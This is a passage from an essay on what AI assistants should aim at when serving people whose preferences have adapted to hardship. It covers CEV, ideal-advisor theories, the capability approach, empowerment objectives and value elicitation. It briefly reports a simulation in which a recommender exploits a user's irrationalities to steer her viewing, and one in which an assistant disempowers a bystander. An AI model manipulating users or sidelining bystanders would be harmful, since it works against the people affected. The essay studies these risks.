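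An economist can rank more of a person's options by ignoring choices she made while mistaken about them. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they have looked only to the left. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore that choice, since the visitors don't want to be run over, and rely on choices the visitors make when they notice the traffic. Evidence for ignoring a choice can come from a test of what the person knew, from her own statement that she misunderstood, or from neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when a user sees things associated with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices the user makes away from those cues, such as commitments she makes in advance.

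Suppose Asha takes a small plate on thirty evenings when both sizes are available, and a large one during a power cut because she can't see. Across all 31 choices, she doesn't unambiguously choose either size over the other, because she has taken each at least once. If the assistant excludes the choice made during the power cut, she unambiguously chooses small plates. Excluding it is reasonable, but if Asha has learned to want little, doing so makes the assistant more confident in a conclusion that leaves her underfed.

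Asha's other choices could be dropped if she wrongly expected a large meal to make her ill. But if she knows what is on each plate and what it would do for her, she has not made the kind of mistake Bernheim and Rangel have in mind. When nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who can process information properly. A designer could likewise consult women of Asha's build and workload who have always had enough to eat. But the designer would then be setting aside Asha's choices because she is poor, which is a different criterion from faulty information.

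The method also can't detect that she is going without for her children. Bernheim and Rangel treat something as part of an option if it would stay the same when somebody else chose for her. Her children would be just as hungry if somebody else chose the large plate for her, so her options are a small plate with fed children and a large plate with hungry ones. She knowingly picks the first every time. Because the method defines her welfare by her choices, it counts that option as better for her.

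Asha can't settle which of her choices should count by choosing among them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this would be one more choice, made at a particular time and setting. An economist would need a reason to trust it over the others, and asking her to choose again would only raise the same question.

### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers who base welfare on desires have usually appealed to the desires people would have with better information and under better conditions, because people can want things that would disappoint them and fail to want things they would love. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

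*Against utilitarianism* describes Richard Brandt's 1979 version of utilitarianism as measuring utility by how far a person's life satisfies the desires she would have if she were fully informed. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* quotes two definitions that are more exact. John Harsanyi's, from 1982, says a person's rational wants are the preferences he would have if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Peter Railton's, from 1986, concerns what a person "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends.

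Railton imagines a person's fully informed self as her adviser, because what the informed self would do in her place can be a poor guide to what she should do. If she wants to see a film, she should look up when it starts, but her informed self would already know and wouldn't bother. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the adviser can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Its recommendations are therefore limited by what it could reliably tell her.

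These corrections would help Asha if she eats little because of a false belief, but they may not if she has learned to want little. Suppose a large plate would give her four more hours of energy a day, but she dislikes heavy meals enough to value one at −2. If she values an hour of energy at 1, learning about the four hours would lead her to choose the large plate, because 4 is more than 2. If years of hardship have taught her to value an hour at only 0.25, the four hours are worth 1 to her, and she still takes the small plate even though she has all the facts and reasons perfectly well.

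A defender of Railton could reply that she isn't *vividly* informed until she can fully imagine a life with that energy, and that she would then value it more. That may be true, since the families in Ethiopia raised their aspirations after watching films about people like themselves. But the definition doesn't guarantee it, and a woman who remembers being well fed may still not miss it.

If Asha takes the small plate to leave food for her children, full information may make her more determined, because knowing exactly how much they need gives her a better reason to take it. Her ideal adviser loves the children too, and would presumably want her to want them fed. Filtering out preferences about other people would remove her concern for the children, but the adviser would then be ignoring what matters most to her.

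### Choosing the better conditions

A better test for the devoted mother is to ask what she would want if her children had plenty whichever plate she took. For the woman who has learned to want little, the assistant would have to imagine what she would want after a long period with enough food, perhaps among women who eat as much as they need. If she thinks a good mother should be hungry, the assistant might also have to imagine her without that belief.

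Someone has to decide which conditions count as better. A well-fed year would give Asha new experience, but so would a year of fasting in a convent, and she might come out of that wanting even less. A designer who relies on what Asha would want after the well-fed year is privileging one version of her reward function, in Carroll and colleagues' terms.

The reason for choosing a year of plenty over a year of fasting is fairly neutral. Asha could eat either a little or a lot during a year of plenty, so it lets her compare more options. This doesn't settle whose company she should keep, because she would learn something both from women who are proud of eating last and from women who expect an equal share. A designer who prefers the second group because they would teach her self-respect has already decided that self-respect is good for her.

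*Against utilitarianism* quotes a more general difficulty that the philosopher David Enoch raised in 2005. A flat battery is a reason to distrust a watch only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if what is good for Asha is simply whatever she wants, it is unclear why her wants under better conditions should have more authority than her wants now.

One argument for correcting a person's preferences is that she already wants some corrections. If she chooses a soup because she wrongly thinks it is nourishing, telling her so helps her get what she wanted. This is a good defence of correcting her beliefs, but it doesn't justify replacing the standards by which she judges a meal, unless she wants those corrected too or the designer has an independent reason to think they are too low. Her being underfed would be such a reason, but it relies on a view of what is good for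 her.

### Extrapolating what humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious correction as a goal for a future superintelligent machine, though the same ideas apply to one person. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. The machine would work out humanity's volition by imagining people changed in four ways.

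| If we… | Yudkowsky's illustration | What it might mean for Asha |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | She learns how much food she needs |
| thought faster | Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana finds a simple one | She finds a way to feed everyone on the same budget |
| were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody | She becomes the more selfless mother she wishes she were |
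| had grown up farther together | People's wishes develop through contact with others, not "alone in a padded cell" | She learns from women who eat more, or from women who eat last |

The first two changes have mostly the same limits as full information. The third could make things worse for Asha by strengthening her self-denial. The fourth might help her, depending on whom she grows up with. Yudkowsky says that the machine should include social forces that contribute to "niceness", and might decide that others aren't worth including. He also wants it to count only the desires that people would want counted. That leaves less for the designer to decide, but Asha's view of which desires should count is also a product of her upbringing.

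Yudkowsky wants the machine to measure how reliable the result is, and names three warning signs. *Spread* means that a person's volition is unpredictable. *Muddle* means that it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. The distance is short if Asha would readily agree once she heard the facts, and longer if she would agree only after years of eating well.

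All three should weaken instructions to do something much more than they weaken warnings against it. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand now, that would be a good reason to keep the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. Likewise, the assistant should keep larger meals available to Asha but be slow to insist on them. When the predictions become too chaotic, an early version of the machine should stop or ask its programmers.

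Extrapolation also has to settle differences between people's wishes. Yudkowsky would weigh how strongly and consistently people want something, so that a firm wish of 10% of humanity could counter a faint, confused wish of 60%. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract puzzle to question how much their extrapolated wishes would have in common.

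Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that people treat their friends this way, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running their lives for their own good. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. He expects a superintelligent machine to make these predictions more reliably, but a household assistant is in much the same position as the friend.

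### Whether anyone could compare whole lives

Critics doubt that even an ideal adviser could compare lives as different as a monk's and a politician's. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this problem makes the whole approach unworkable. According to *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, he claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who remembers a thousand lives may misjudge how each one seemed to the person living it.

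Sobel also suspects that the process could drive the adviser mad. If it didn't, the adviser might become so used to perfection that they would think an ordinary life worse than death, as we might think of life with a severe brain injury. Finally, the adviser may give different advice at different times, and any rule for choosing among these opinions needs to be justified. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who would become a perfectionist about marriage if she married, and would then wish she were single. If she stayed single, her standards would be lower and she would wish she were married.

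Norlin (1995) reviews two related objections that Connie Rosati made in 1995. The first is that what is good for a person must connect with something she cares about. A tactless woman's adviser needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends. If the woman has no empathy herself, she may care no more about the adviser's advice than someone who hates chocolate cares about the orders of a chocolate-obsessed version of himself. The second objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Fully appreciating both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity takes two different kinds of person, and an adviser who could become either would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

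*Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* replies to Sobel with a "parliament", an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine simulates several versions of the person, developed from different starting times and in different directions, and they vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life or forget any of them, but this also means that no member can compare them all. The choice of members can also decide the result. If seven of ten simulated Ashas had grown up hungry, the parliament might well choose small plates.

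A second reply is that the adviser needn't be perfect. *Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no ethical theory could supply. Norlin similarly argues that Rosati's objections apply to knowing everything about one's options, but not to knowing as much as one can. This reply seems right for practical purposes. We can decide whether Asha would be better off with enough to eat without comparing her life to a monk's, and other women in her village may have lived both with enough food and without it.

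*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) answers another of Rosati's points, that full information leaves out the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts personal ideals among a person's motives, so an informed judgement can draw on them. This makes the adviser's opinion more recognisably Asha's own, but if her ideal is to be a mother who eats last, it also gives that ideal more influence.

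In a comment on the article about ideal advisers, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that counted as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the lives he might lead by his present values. That rule protects him from the heroin, but it would also have Asha judge a well-fed life by the values she formed under scarcity.

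### Inferring goals behind biased choices

Programs can already make some of the smaller corrections. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one that jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation. It models temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. The order reverses when both rewards are a month further away, because $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44.

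In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers either that she chooses very erratically or that she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%, while a program without a model of temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. The experiment compared the program's answers with people's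 guesses rather than with anyone's known preferences, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

The program can identify a bias only when behaviour would look odd without one. Asha's behaviour is regular whether she has learned to want little or is feeding her children. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) instead divides a person into an impulsive system and a deliberate one, each with its own rewards. This gives a clear measure of welfare, provided that the deliberate system's rewards are the person's true ones. If Asha's impulse is to eat and her considered decision is to leave food for her children, that assumption implies that she truly prefers the small plate.

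Knowing someone's biases also makes it easier to exploit that person. In a simulation in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a recommender that knew both a user's preferences and her irrationalities got her to watch its chosen video about 77% of the time. One that always offered the video she would prefer succeeded about 46% of the time. A company that wanted views would have a reason to choose the first, even though exploiting users' irrationalities did not benefit them.

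### Recommending what people would ideally choose

Another approach is to ask people what they would like to want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train models that predict both kinds of preference from a new person's reactions to 42 of the articles, then recommended that person one of the other ten. The table covers the 2,504 of the main study's 6,488 participants for whom the two kinds of recommendation differed. Ratings are from 1 to 7.

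| | Recommended by actual preferences | Recommended by ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Every participant had to read the recommended article, whatever she chose, so differences in the ratings don't come from who decided to read. The study is good evidence that clicks and considered preferences can conflict. It is weaker evidence about welfare, since people judged a single article immediately after reading it, and may feel better off for reading personal finance tips they never use. People may also name ideals they think they ought to have. For example, Asha might say she would ideally eat even less.

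Conversation can help people work out what they think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a chatbot show people examples of a machine's behaviour, guess which features mattered to them, and suggest others to consider. A language model then used the conversation to predict their judgements of new cases. In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple-picker behaved respectfully. The predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In another, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

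The method needs few examples, but training on more data can give better predictions. In the car study, a simple network trained on 30 of each person's judgements reached 79% accuracy. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the chatbot suggested new features, and they judged the test cases after the conversation, so the program was partly predicting opinions it had helped to form. Those opinions may be more carefully considered than the earlier ones, but the program's accuracy doesn't show that they are.

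Trials show how hard it is to turn considered preferences into a better service. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview drew out preferences that participants hadn't mentioned in their own descriptions. They approved these additions but didn't prefer the resulting feeds, partly because minor interests crowded out the main ones. The researchers have since added a step in which people rank their priorities. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds based on what young adults said they wanted resembled a feed designed to maximise engagement even less than random feeds did.

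*Compass* (2026) prompts people to reflect while they scroll. Users said they felt more mindful. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. Users made 73 of their 92 adjustments directly in the feed. The comparison group's controls were outside the feed, and one person in that group forgot the controls existed.

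Asha's assistant could similarly ask her, as she serves dinner, whether she would take the same plate if the children had already eaten. A devoted mother could probably answer that easily. But if she has learned to want little, the useful question is what she would want after a year of eating well, and she may not predict that any better than the assistant can.

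## Capabilities, norms and reasons as alternatives to preferences

An assistant that corrects Asha's preferences is still trying to give her what she wants, or what she would want if she were better placed. It could instead focus on what she is able to do, what a good assistant ought to do, or the reasons behind her choices.

### What a person is able to do and be

In a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, Sen argued that neither people's possessions nor their satisfaction shows how well off they are. Two women with the same amount of rice may not be equally well nourished if one is pregnant or has a parasite. Sen proposed looking instead at what people can do with what they have.

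In the capability approach, which grew out of this idea, a person's functionings are the things she actually does or is, such as being well nourished, reading or taking part in village meetings. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something she has reason to value. A man who is fasting may be as undernourished as a man who is starving, but he has the capability to be well nourished because he could choose to eat.

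Under the capability approach, the assistant would judge whether Asha is able to eat well by checking how much food the house has, whether she is healthy enough to benefit from it, and whether anyone would punish her for taking more. It would not consider how much she asks for, so a shortage would still count as a disadvantage even if it had taught her to want little. Sugden's opportunity standard also doesn't depend on how much she has learned to want, but it treats any extra option as an improvement, while under the capability approach it also matters whether the options are worth having.

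The approach can also account for her generosity if the assistant looks at combinations of functionings. Suppose the pot holds enough for either Asha or her children. She can't both eat well and have well-fed children, which the assistant would miss if it checked only whether she could take a large plate. If the assistant finds more food, she gains that combination. If she then gives her dinner to a neighbour, she still has the capability and has chosen to use the food differently.

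People may not use a capability they have. If Asha has plenty of food but still eats little out of habit, she remains underfed. Nussbaum generally wants governments to secure capabilities for adults and let them decide whether to use them. An assistant that followed Nussbaum would stock the kitchen, make sure Asha knew about the food, and let her decide how much to eat.

### Who writes the list, and who sets the weights

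Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, and thinks that a just society would bring everyone up to a minimum level of each:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health, including adequate food and shelter
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- using one's senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment to people and things
- practical reason, or reflecting on how to live
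- living with others and having their respect
- living with nature and other species
- play
- control over one's environment, through politics and property.

Sen has refused to fix a list of capabilities because he thinks the relevant ones depend on the purpose of the assessment and on what people conclude through public discussion. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns also objects to a single list. She argues that nobody can know the needs of every culture well enough to write one, and that a list needs a legitimate process behind it before governments can use it. Instead, she proposes a procedure for choosing capabilities.

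These objections matter less for food than for most other things. Hardly anyone thinks it is good for Asha to be unable to eat enough, so the assistant can include nutrition without settling whether play belongs on the list. But a short list of uncontroversial items would leave out much of what makes her life go well.

Weighing the items is harder. Suppose the household can afford either more food for Asha or a reading class for her, and she is below the minimum in both nutrition and education. The assistant can learn from Nussbaum's list that both matter, but not which to buy. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which the approach helped to inspire, gives health, education and income equal weight, but that is also a choice. Tasioulas doubts that there is always a best answer. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without any single career being best for her, and he sees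 this as a reason to let people make such decisions themselves. That would leave the choice between food and the class to Asha, whose low expectations were the reason for looking beyond her preferences.

Whether a capability standard is paternalistic depends partly on who pays. If a public scheme sends the household more food because Asha can't eat well, nobody has overruled her. But if the assistant manages Asha's own money and she wants to spend it all on her daughter's schoolbooks, buying food for Asha instead, to secure her capability, takes away something she cares about more. Hiding the small plates to make her eat would be even more paternalistic. The approach is therefore more convincing for deciding what a household is owed than for deciding how to spend Asha's money.

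Even the public scheme relies on a standard that someone else chose. London and Heidari, whose work is mentioned in *Full-Stack Alignment*, define the benefit of AI assistance in terms of capabilities and functionings, to distinguish trivial help from help with a person's life plans. A designer who used this definition would have to decide which capabilities count, and Asha should at least be able to see and challenge that decision.

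### Enlarging what a person can bring about

Some computer scientists have built assistants that try to increase a person's control over her surroundings without working out what she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measured this control by a quantity called empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s).

Here, s is her present situation, A is a sequence of her actions, and S is the situation she ends up in after a fixed number of steps. I is the mutual information between A and S, which is how much knowing her actions would help an observer predict where she ends up. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, regardless of what she actually does.

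If the result of every action is certain, Asha's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations she could reach. With base-2 logarithms, a cupboard with one size of plate gives her 0 bits, two sizes give her 1 bit, and four give her 2. Options that lead to no new situation add nothing, so in an example from Du and colleagues, a robot does not increase a person's empowerment by opening a door that is too small for them, or a second door to the same place.

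One experiment tested the idea on a simulated person who was walking to a goal but was hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. It compared an assistant that used the idea with assistants that tried to infer the goal from her movements. The table shows how often she reached the goal in 100 trials.

| What the assistant did | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
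|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 100% |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Inferred the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Increased her empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they moved a block onto the person's true goal. She then stood next to the block and waited, which gave them no further clue. The empowering assistant avoided this failure but was slower. From the centre, the person took 4.8 steps on average with its help, compared with 2.6 with a goal-inferring assistant that chose between two candidate goals, one of which was hers.

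Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft with help from a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. The success rate rose from 17% to 33% when the copilot's training included a bonus for the spread of positions the craft could reach, a rough substitute for empowerment. If the bonus was too large, though, the copilot hovered, which kept many positions within reach but prevented people from landing.

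Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooking game, with a program trained to imitate human players in place of the human. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with their assistant, 39 with one that inferred rewards, and 69 with one that acted at random. Their assistant also did best in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. They didn't test it with real people.

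They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, increasing their measure raises a guaranteed minimum for people's average reward. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and that their possible goals are spread evenly over every situation. Because the guarantee averages over all these possible goals, it offers little assurance to someone with particular needs.

Their measure, effective empowerment, also has a drawback for Asha because it replaces the maximum in the formula with the person's current behaviour. If we count only her choice of plate and she took a large one 27% of the time, having both sizes would give her 0.84 bits. If she always takes a small one, she gets 0 bits whether or not there are large plates, because her actions never vary and so can't help anyone predict the result. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore gain nothing by offering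 large plates to a woman who had stopped wanting them. Under Du and colleagues' original definition, having both sizes would still give her 1 bit.

Neither measure accounts for how good the options are. A choice among eight thin soups scores 3 bits, while a choice between thin soup and a proper dinner scores only 1. Under the capability approach, the choice that includes the dinner would count as better. Having more options can also conflict with living a good life. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, and an assistant shouldn't discourage them from becoming parents for that reason.

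### One person's power and another's

An assistant that gives one person more control may leave others with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues struggle to find one.

They studied this in simulated grids where a user and a bystander each walked to their own goals while an assistant moved boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander had less effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on conditions.

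The simulated bystanders couldn't adapt or object, as real people might, and the grids don't show how often the problem occurs in homes or offices. But it arose because the assistant ignored the bystander, without any hostility. How often it arose depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even in the same grids, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm, so designers have some control over it.

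One remedy would be to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective with a weight λ, but a designer would have to choose that weight, just as she does when adding up preferences. An assistant working for Asha's mother-in-law could increase the mother-in-law's empowerment by giving her sole control of the food, at Asha's expense. Nussbaum's approach rules this out more directly, because each person has her own claim to a minimum.

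### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms for their role. They argue that preferences can't be the ultimate target because people construct them from values and reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates each option by several separate standards. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, if she can, and acts on the result.

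Asha might judge a plate by whether it leaves enough for the children, whether it will fill her up, and what her mother-in-law will think. If food became plentiful, every plate would leave enough for the children, so an assistant that knew these standards could predict that she would choose by the other two.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learned rewards are adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. A general assistant needs a broader standard, which they base on what makes someone a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When a choice is hard, it gives her relevant information without pretending to know the best answer. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people.

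They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who compare chatbot answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful rather than which they would like for themselves, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard for chatbots.

The standard should be one that the people affected could agree on, which can give a different result from adding up preferences. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also think people could more easily agree on a limited set of norms than on how to compare everyone's preferences, partly because companies and governments with different interests could all benefit from agreeing on norms.

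For a meal planner, one such norm might be to warn the household whenever a plan leaves someone short of food. The assistant could follow it without knowing why Asha takes the small plate. The warning would be useful whether she had learned to want little or was leaving food for her children. It would do little harm if she had a small appetite, as long as the assistant took her size and workload into account.

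### Collecting the reasons behind choices

Designers can also ask people directly for the values behind their choices. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

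They tested a method based on this definition with a representative sample of 500 Americans. The participants considered three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering the question.
2. It turns the answer into a "values card", which describes what to pay attention to.
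3. Participants see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation.
4. These judgements form a "moral graph", in which links lead from each value to ones that participants consider wiser.

The interviews often moved people away from slogans. *Full-Stack Alignment* reports that people who at first wanted the chatbot, for biblical reasons, to tell the girl not to have an abortion came to focus on things like helping her consult mentors with more life experience. A supporter of abortion rights could accept that too. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, though nobody had designated them as experts.

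Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. These figures are high for such divisive questions, but they measure whether people liked the process, not whether it found the wisest values. The chatbot helped people put their values into words, so it may have influenced those values. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial doesn't show whether the resulting advice would be any better.

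*Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares some of its authors with that study, calls for more "thick models of value", which would represent why people care about something and how their values fit together. For example, an assistant asked about healthy living might learn that the user wants energy and enjoyment, not just the longest possible life. The paper also criticises giving AI systems principles in ordinary language without further structure. An instruction to "be helpful", on its own, doesn't settle whether a chatbot should answer a student's take-home exam. The paper acknowledges that its own approach is "still mostly theoretical".

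AI alignment research seldom uses methods like these. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read, 9% based values on principles and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

### Whether reasons and norms can adapt too

If Asha's preferences can adapt to scarcity, so can the reasons she gives for them. Suppose she says that a good mother eats last. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes four ways to distinguish values from tastes, fads and outside pressure, and her principle looks like a value by most of them.

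| Does the principle… | "A good mother eats last" |
|---|---|
| express something people care about for its own sake? | Yes, if Asha sincerely honours it |
| have a basis in real practices or moral experience? | Yes, if the women around her live by it |
| serve a basic purpose, such as helping people live together? | Yes, since it protects children when food is short |
| improve on another value, for example by correcting an omission? | Perhaps, compared with "everyone for herself" |

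The fourth question gives her the best chance of revising the principle. She might come to think that a good mother keeps herself strong enough to look after her children. That value includes what she already cares about and adds something she had left out, so she could adopt it without deciding that her devotion was a mistake.

Whether a moral graph would lead her there depends on who takes part. If most of the women in her village grew up eating last, they may judge eating last to be the wiser value. Listening to people with direct experience worked well for abortion advice, but the women with the most experience of hunger may also have adapted to it the most. Including women who have lived both with and without enough food would help, although a designer would have to seek them out deliberately.

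Agreement has a related weakness. Suppose Asha and her mother-in-law have ten bowls of rice to share. If they can't agree on a rule, the mother-in-law takes five, Asha gets one, and four go to waste. A rule that divides the gain from agreement equally gives the mother-in-law seven bowls and Asha three. Both get more than they would without agreement, and both might sincerely accept the rule, but Asha gets less than her mother-in-law because she started with less power.

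Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this. They suggest that an agreement may be fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting position, or if it rests on reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. If each woman would get three bowls without a rule, the same division of the gain gives them five each. The second test may help even more, since Asha could reasonably reject a rule that leaves her hungry, even if she never would reject it. But somebody has to judge which starting position is fair and which rejections are reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow designers to use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which leaves even more to the designers' judgement.

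The moral graph has a similar limit. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that it isn't the best method for situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Asha's household may be such a situation.

### The reply from those who favour preferences

A defender of preferences can point out that all these alternatives still depend on what people choose, say or approve. People have to judge what belongs on Nussbaum's list, and they have to agree on norms. A moral graph is built from comparisons, as a reward model is, but participants pick the wiser of two values instead of the better of two answers. Empowerment comes closest to doing without such judgements, but it doesn't distinguish a good dinner from an eighth thin soup. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that economists who correct preferences have to bring in outside judgements about what is good for people,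 but its own tests for values require such judgements too.

This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to avoid human judgement, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't hope to avoid it. They accept preferences as data about people's values and object only to making preferences the target.

Suppose a blood test shows that Asha is anaemic, and she still rates her small dinners at five stars after hearing the result. If the assistant's target is her informed preferences, it should accept the rating, because she already knows about the anaemia. But if its target is her ability to be well nourished, the anaemia is a reason to keep checking whether she can get better food, however many stars she gives.

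The second assistant is more likely to notice that something is wrong. It can also overrule her more easily, because its designers let some evidence about her life outweigh her own judgment. They can limit that power by having the assistant use the evidence to decide what to offer her, and letting her decide whether to accept.
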